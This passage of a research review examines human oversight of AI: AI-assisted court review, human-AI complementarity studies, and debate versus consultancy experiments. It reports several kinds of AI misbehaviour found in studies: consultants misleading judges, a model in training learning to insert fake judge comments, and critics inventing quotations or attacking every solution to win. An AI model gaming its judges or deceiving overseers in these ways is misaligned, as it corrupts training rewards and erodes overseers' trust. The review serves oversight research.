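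The roles can also be reversed. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model describe video clips in detail. Trained people critiqued the descriptions, and the model revised them. This was more accurate and efficient than having people edit the text themselves, perhaps because they could focus on comparing the description with the video. However, these annotators were trained experts, and the task is easier to oversee than one that needs specialist knowledge, because anyone can see whether a camera moves.

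A study of court work gives some of the clearest evidence that AI help can improve human review. If a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, an American court can rule against them without a trial, in what is called a default judgment. The court is still supposed to check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as that the debt is not too old. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, attorneys have about four minutes per case.

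In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that indicates whether each of seven requirements is met and highlights the supporting passages in the case files. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took about 26% less time.

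Most cases met most of the requirements, so accuracy alone is a poor measure here. The table adds up the results for all seven requirements over 204 case reviews and includes a hypothetical reviewer who approves everything.

| | Average accuracy | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% | 67 of 89 |
| Students with the assistant | 94% | 75 of 89 |
| Approving everything | 94% | 0 of 89 |

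The imaginary reviewer matches the assisted students' accuracy without catching any defects. The assisted students still did better than the unaided students, catching eight more defects and raising only about half as many false alarms. But most of their gain in accuracy came from raising fewer false alarms, and eight extra defects are too few to estimate how much the assistance helped them catch defects.

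The assisted students also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students got right.

People could check answers more easily in the court task than in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, the student can open the highlighted page and read the date, which is much faster than searching 55 pages of documents for it. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved searching through several pages. A claim about surgery or Lojban may take a non-expert many searches to check, and they may misunderstand what they find.

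The students were new to this work, unlike court staff, and used the assistant for only a few hours. People may check less carefully after seeing the assistant be right hundreds of times. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Do people and AI usually do better together?

The court study may not be typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Results tended to be worse for decisions and better for creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The latter result is discouraging for attempts to oversee systems that outperform people.

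Many of these experiments used much weaker AI than today's, and the review found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison with the better partner is also strict, because a pair can fail it and still do better than the person would have done alone.

A newer experiment suggests the problem remains with stronger models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. People scored 49.9% by majority vote, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on each side's confidence scored only 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5-mini alone that was too small for the study to detect reliably.

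People could add little to the model's accuracy because they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor predictor of its mistakes, and it did not predict them at all on the questions about deception.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. People mostly improved by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching mistakes.

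AI help can make people worse at catching mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts. When the assistant showed its verdict with evidence and reasoning, raters did significantly worse than unaided raters on the cases the assistant got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would remove the benefit of involving a person.

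### What a fair test needs

These experiments suggest that a test of whether a method lets people oversee a model should compare assisted people with the model alone. Outscoring unaided people is not enough, because assisted people could do that by copying a model that is better than they are at the task. The comparison should also use the method that gets the best results from the model. On MMLU, assisted participants led the model by 18 points when it was asked directly, but by ten points when its best method was used.

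Recchia and colleagues recommend a further comparison with people who see only the model's preferred answer and its argument for it. In real oversight, judges will often know or guess what the model claims. Someone asked to check whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals may be inclined to believe it before any method of oversight begins. A group that does the same research without seeing the AI's answer would show whether the help does harm.

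The test also needs enough questions that the model answers wrongly, and separate results for them. Researchers need about 100 mistakes to estimate the share that people catch with a margin of error of ten percentage points. If a model is right 95% of the time, they would need about 2,000 randomly chosen questions to get that many mistakes.

Researchers can save work by choosing more questions that the model gets wrong, but participants may then notice and become more suspicious than they would be in practice. Researchers can also plant mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, first without help and then after seeing an AI judge's scores. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes,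 so a test should ideally include both.

Finally, the experiments need harder questions. If a method works only when people already know many of the answers, it will help less as they know fewer of them. Researchers could choose questions on which unaided people do no better than chance, increase the difficulty in steps, and measure at each step how many of the model's mistakes people catch and how many correct answers they reject. They would need to repeat this with stronger models, whose mistakes may be rarer and more convincing. They would also need new questions, because leading models now score above the 90% that Bowman and colleagues used as the expert level on MMLU, so by that measure experts no longer outperform the models on it.

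## Debates between AIs judged by people

People who question a single AI often defer to it, even when it is wrong. Debate adds a second AI, which can win only by exposing the first one's mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have measured how well people judge these debates. More recently, they have also used debate to train models, but with AI judges.

### What consultancy measures

To find out what the second debater adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single AI that argues for one answer. They choose that answer at random from one right and one wrong answer, so a judge who always believes the AI scores 50% on average, the same as one who guesses.

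*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which introduced consultancy in 2023, describes it as a worst case of RLHF. A consultant told to defend a false answer shows how badly a model that has only learned to sound truthful could mislead people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

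Real models are usually right more than half the time, so making the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore uses "open" consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chose. Debates with assigned sides also have a limitation: they test whether judges can spot the false side, but not whether a debater who was free to choose would pick the true one.

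### Stories the judge has not read

The first studies used hard questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested written debates between people, first with one turn per side and then with two. Neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each debate, the debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. A round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

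The judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop at any time. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Going from 80% to 90% on the right answer improves the score by 0.17, which is worth the 0.05 that another round costs. Like the quadratic rule, this formula rewards honest probabilities. The penalty also stops judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

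When Michael and colleagues had people argue, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, no real difference. In 46% of the mistakes judges made in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In human consultancies, 52% of mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the evidence. The team infers that more skilful arguers should make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the study and six of the participants were researchers on the project.

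*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), supported the first half of that prediction with AI debaters. Each debater wrote several arguments, and the team used the one an AI judge rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than it helped the opponent. Human judges were right in 88% of debates, compared with 78% of consultancies.

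In these two studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The judge mainly lacked evidence, which a well-chosen quotation could supply. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

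A very capable AI will probably have both kinds of advantage over its overseer. It may have read documents the overseer has not and may also reason in ways the overseer can't follow. The story experiments provide a lot of evidence about the first problem but little about the second.

### Claims people already have opinions about

People often have strong views about the questions an AI might be asked, which they don't have about an unfamiliar science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Half of these judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite scientific sources. Judges answered before and after three rounds in which they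 could ask questions. The team analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate led by ten points overall. Most of that lead came from people with mainstream views, and the lead among sceptics could be due to chance. The published abstract gives a range of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

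The average for consultancy combines two different results. The study's breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge kept the right answer in only 49% of those sessions.

If h is the share of consultants who argue for the truth, accuracy in consultancy is therefore about

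0.37 + 0.47h

If people reacted in the same way to a more honest consultant, their accuracy would match debate's 70% when the consultant told the truth about 70% of the time. A consultant that told the truth 80% of the time would lead to better judgements than these debates did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate protects people from a consultant that is as likely to mislead as to help, but weaker evidence that debate beats a consultant that is usually right.

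Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. The mean squared error of their probabilities was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single consultant. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than people did after debates but better than they did after consultancies.

### Starting from a false belief

In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after balancing the groups and excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

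The researchers wrote questions about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". To get similar numbers of each, they removed responses at random where one group was too large.

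Participants then chose between two narrower statements. The first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In this example, one copy cited Concorde and the other denied that reliable supersonic airliners had ever existed. Each person saw only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect the result.

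| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Debate corrected 19 people and misled four, a difference that remains significant after adjusting for the study's many comparisons (p = 0.028). Consultancy changed more minds, but misled people about as often as it corrected them. It also raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without making people more accurate.

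The starting figure of 41.3% does not measure what the public knows, because the researchers chose the mix of beliefs among participants and wrote the narrower statements so that people with a false general belief would tend to pick the false one. If 80% of participants had held the true general belief, the same results within each group would have given a rise from about 53% to 65%, or 12 points instead of 16.

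The final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest for a choice between two options. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true figure could be no better than guessing. Debate raised accuracy from below chance to roughly chance or slightly above it, and people with a false general belief still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. If a developer used these verdicts as training labels, about 42% would be wrong, many because of shared false beliefs.

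Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the two separate results suggest. After the exchanges, the two groups' accuracy differed by nine points, which could easily be chance. Their improvement differed by more, 19 points, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error on that difference at about 17.

The study also reports that the benefit carries over to related questions, but it has no good evidence for this. Another 89 people read a debate about one narrow question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. The test of whether 58.4% is better than chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction raises p-values up to a maximum of 1, so this result does not prove that nothing carried over.

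Carro and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on how close 58.4% is to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates. But the uncertainty in the difference extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so nearly the whole benefit could have been lost without the experiment detecting it. A convincing test would need several times as many people.

### What a panel of judges adds

The highest accuracy in the study came from combining judges' votes. After collecting the data, the researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

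The final difference between the two methods is 47 correct groups instead of 45, which is little evidence about the value of weighting by confidence. Voting itself helps about as much as one would expect from averaging out random mistakes. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, people were right 58.6% of the time after reading the debate. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. The groups reuse people from the study's other results, so they do not confirm those results independently.

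Discussing a debate did not make people better at judging it. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This is an early answer to one of AISI's questions, whether raters judge better if they discuss their views first, although these were brief chats between strangers. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each side, and improved by only three points, which could be chance.

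A developer could instead keep only the verdicts that people feel sure about. In the pooled results of the debate and discussion conditions, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% for all judges and 75.0% for those whose confidence was at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts reached that confidence, so each usable label would require three or four judgements. That is about as many as a panel of three needs, and the labels are more accurate, but many questions would be left unlabelled, and those may be the hardest ones.

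### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have reason to test debate on AI judges first. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as people. When its instructions included a profile of a participant's background and beliefs, and the debaters also knew the profile, it was right in 78.5%.

Judges with similar average accuracy can still make different mistakes. Without a profile, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree 58% of the time. The agreement rate implies that GPT-4o misjudged slightly under half of the debates that people misjudged, so a change to the debate's rules might help one kind of judge and not the other.

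Carro and colleagues gave their debates to a wider range of models, with mixed results.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's increase in accuracy and the decrease for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The paper's title says that humans correct their judgements through debate "but Weaker AI Models Do Not". That is harsh, because every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished far more accurate than the people did. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve.

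The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief, so that their accuracy had room to improve. After the debates, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Among people who actually held false beliefs, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have treated these instructions as conflicting. A model that kept the false belief may have been following its instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how persuasive the debates were.

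AI panels differed from human ones too. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, models in a correct minority switched to a wrong answer more often than models in a wrong minority switched to the correct one.

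AI judges can be cheaper and more accurate than laypeople on questions the AI can already answer, but debate is least needed for those questions. AI judges also don't reliably predict how people will respond to a debate. Researchers can use them to discard debate rules that clearly fail, but would still have to test the promising ones on people.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

Debate is meant to be a training method, so to work well it has to improve the model's own answers, whether or not the judge becomes more accurate. In most recent designs, one copy of a model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether to accept it. The proposer earns a reward when the judge accepts.

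*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky and colleagues (May 2026), checks the quality of those rewards without training anything. Weaker models judged solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles after hearing from either the proposer alone or the proposer and a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The last column below gives the change from adding the critic, on a score out of 100 that counts right and wrong solutions equally.

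| Proposer and judge | Task | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

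Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This rule is tentative because it is based on only five pairs. A large gap in problem-solving ability does not explain where debate helped, since the third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap and very different results. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal from June, adds mathematics problems and puts more emphasis on the judge, whose ability has to be above some threshold. In 2019, Irving and Askell suspected that human judges also have to be above some threshold of ability.

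In the three successful pairs, judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. This helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model a mistake, while failing to reward a right one only slows its learning. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training a model against the judge.

Judging is harder when the debaters have been trained to win. An early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) succeeded by having models debate copies of themselves about stories, but it assigned each model a side, so the models could not learn to choose better answers.

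Kenton and colleagues removed that limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study. They found that a critic kept a weaker judge accurate for longer. One Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

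Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained one. The judge's own reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these fake comments did not become common. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate and fell without it, which matters more because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

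Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the proposer reply helped the weaker judge considerably.

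In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems, and the critic exploited the judge much more. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, so a judge that rejects most solutions can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects wrong ones more often than correct ones. Each method was run only once, and Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training.

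It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each, then selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference. But in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only a few dozen questions, and selecting among existing answers puts less pressure on a judge than long training does, so a critic that learns may matter only later in training.

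No published training run appears to have used people as the judges of its debates. Cost is one obvious reason. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates in each training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps, at a computing cost of roughly $250. The COVID-19 sessions took people about 11 minutes each. At that pace, judging one such run would take people about 9,400 hours and cost around $140,000 at $15 an hour.

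A cheaper approach would be to collect human verdicts on a few thousand debates and train a reward model to predict them. Debaters could learn to exploit that model too, so it would need the same checks against new human verdicts and known answers as any other reward model.
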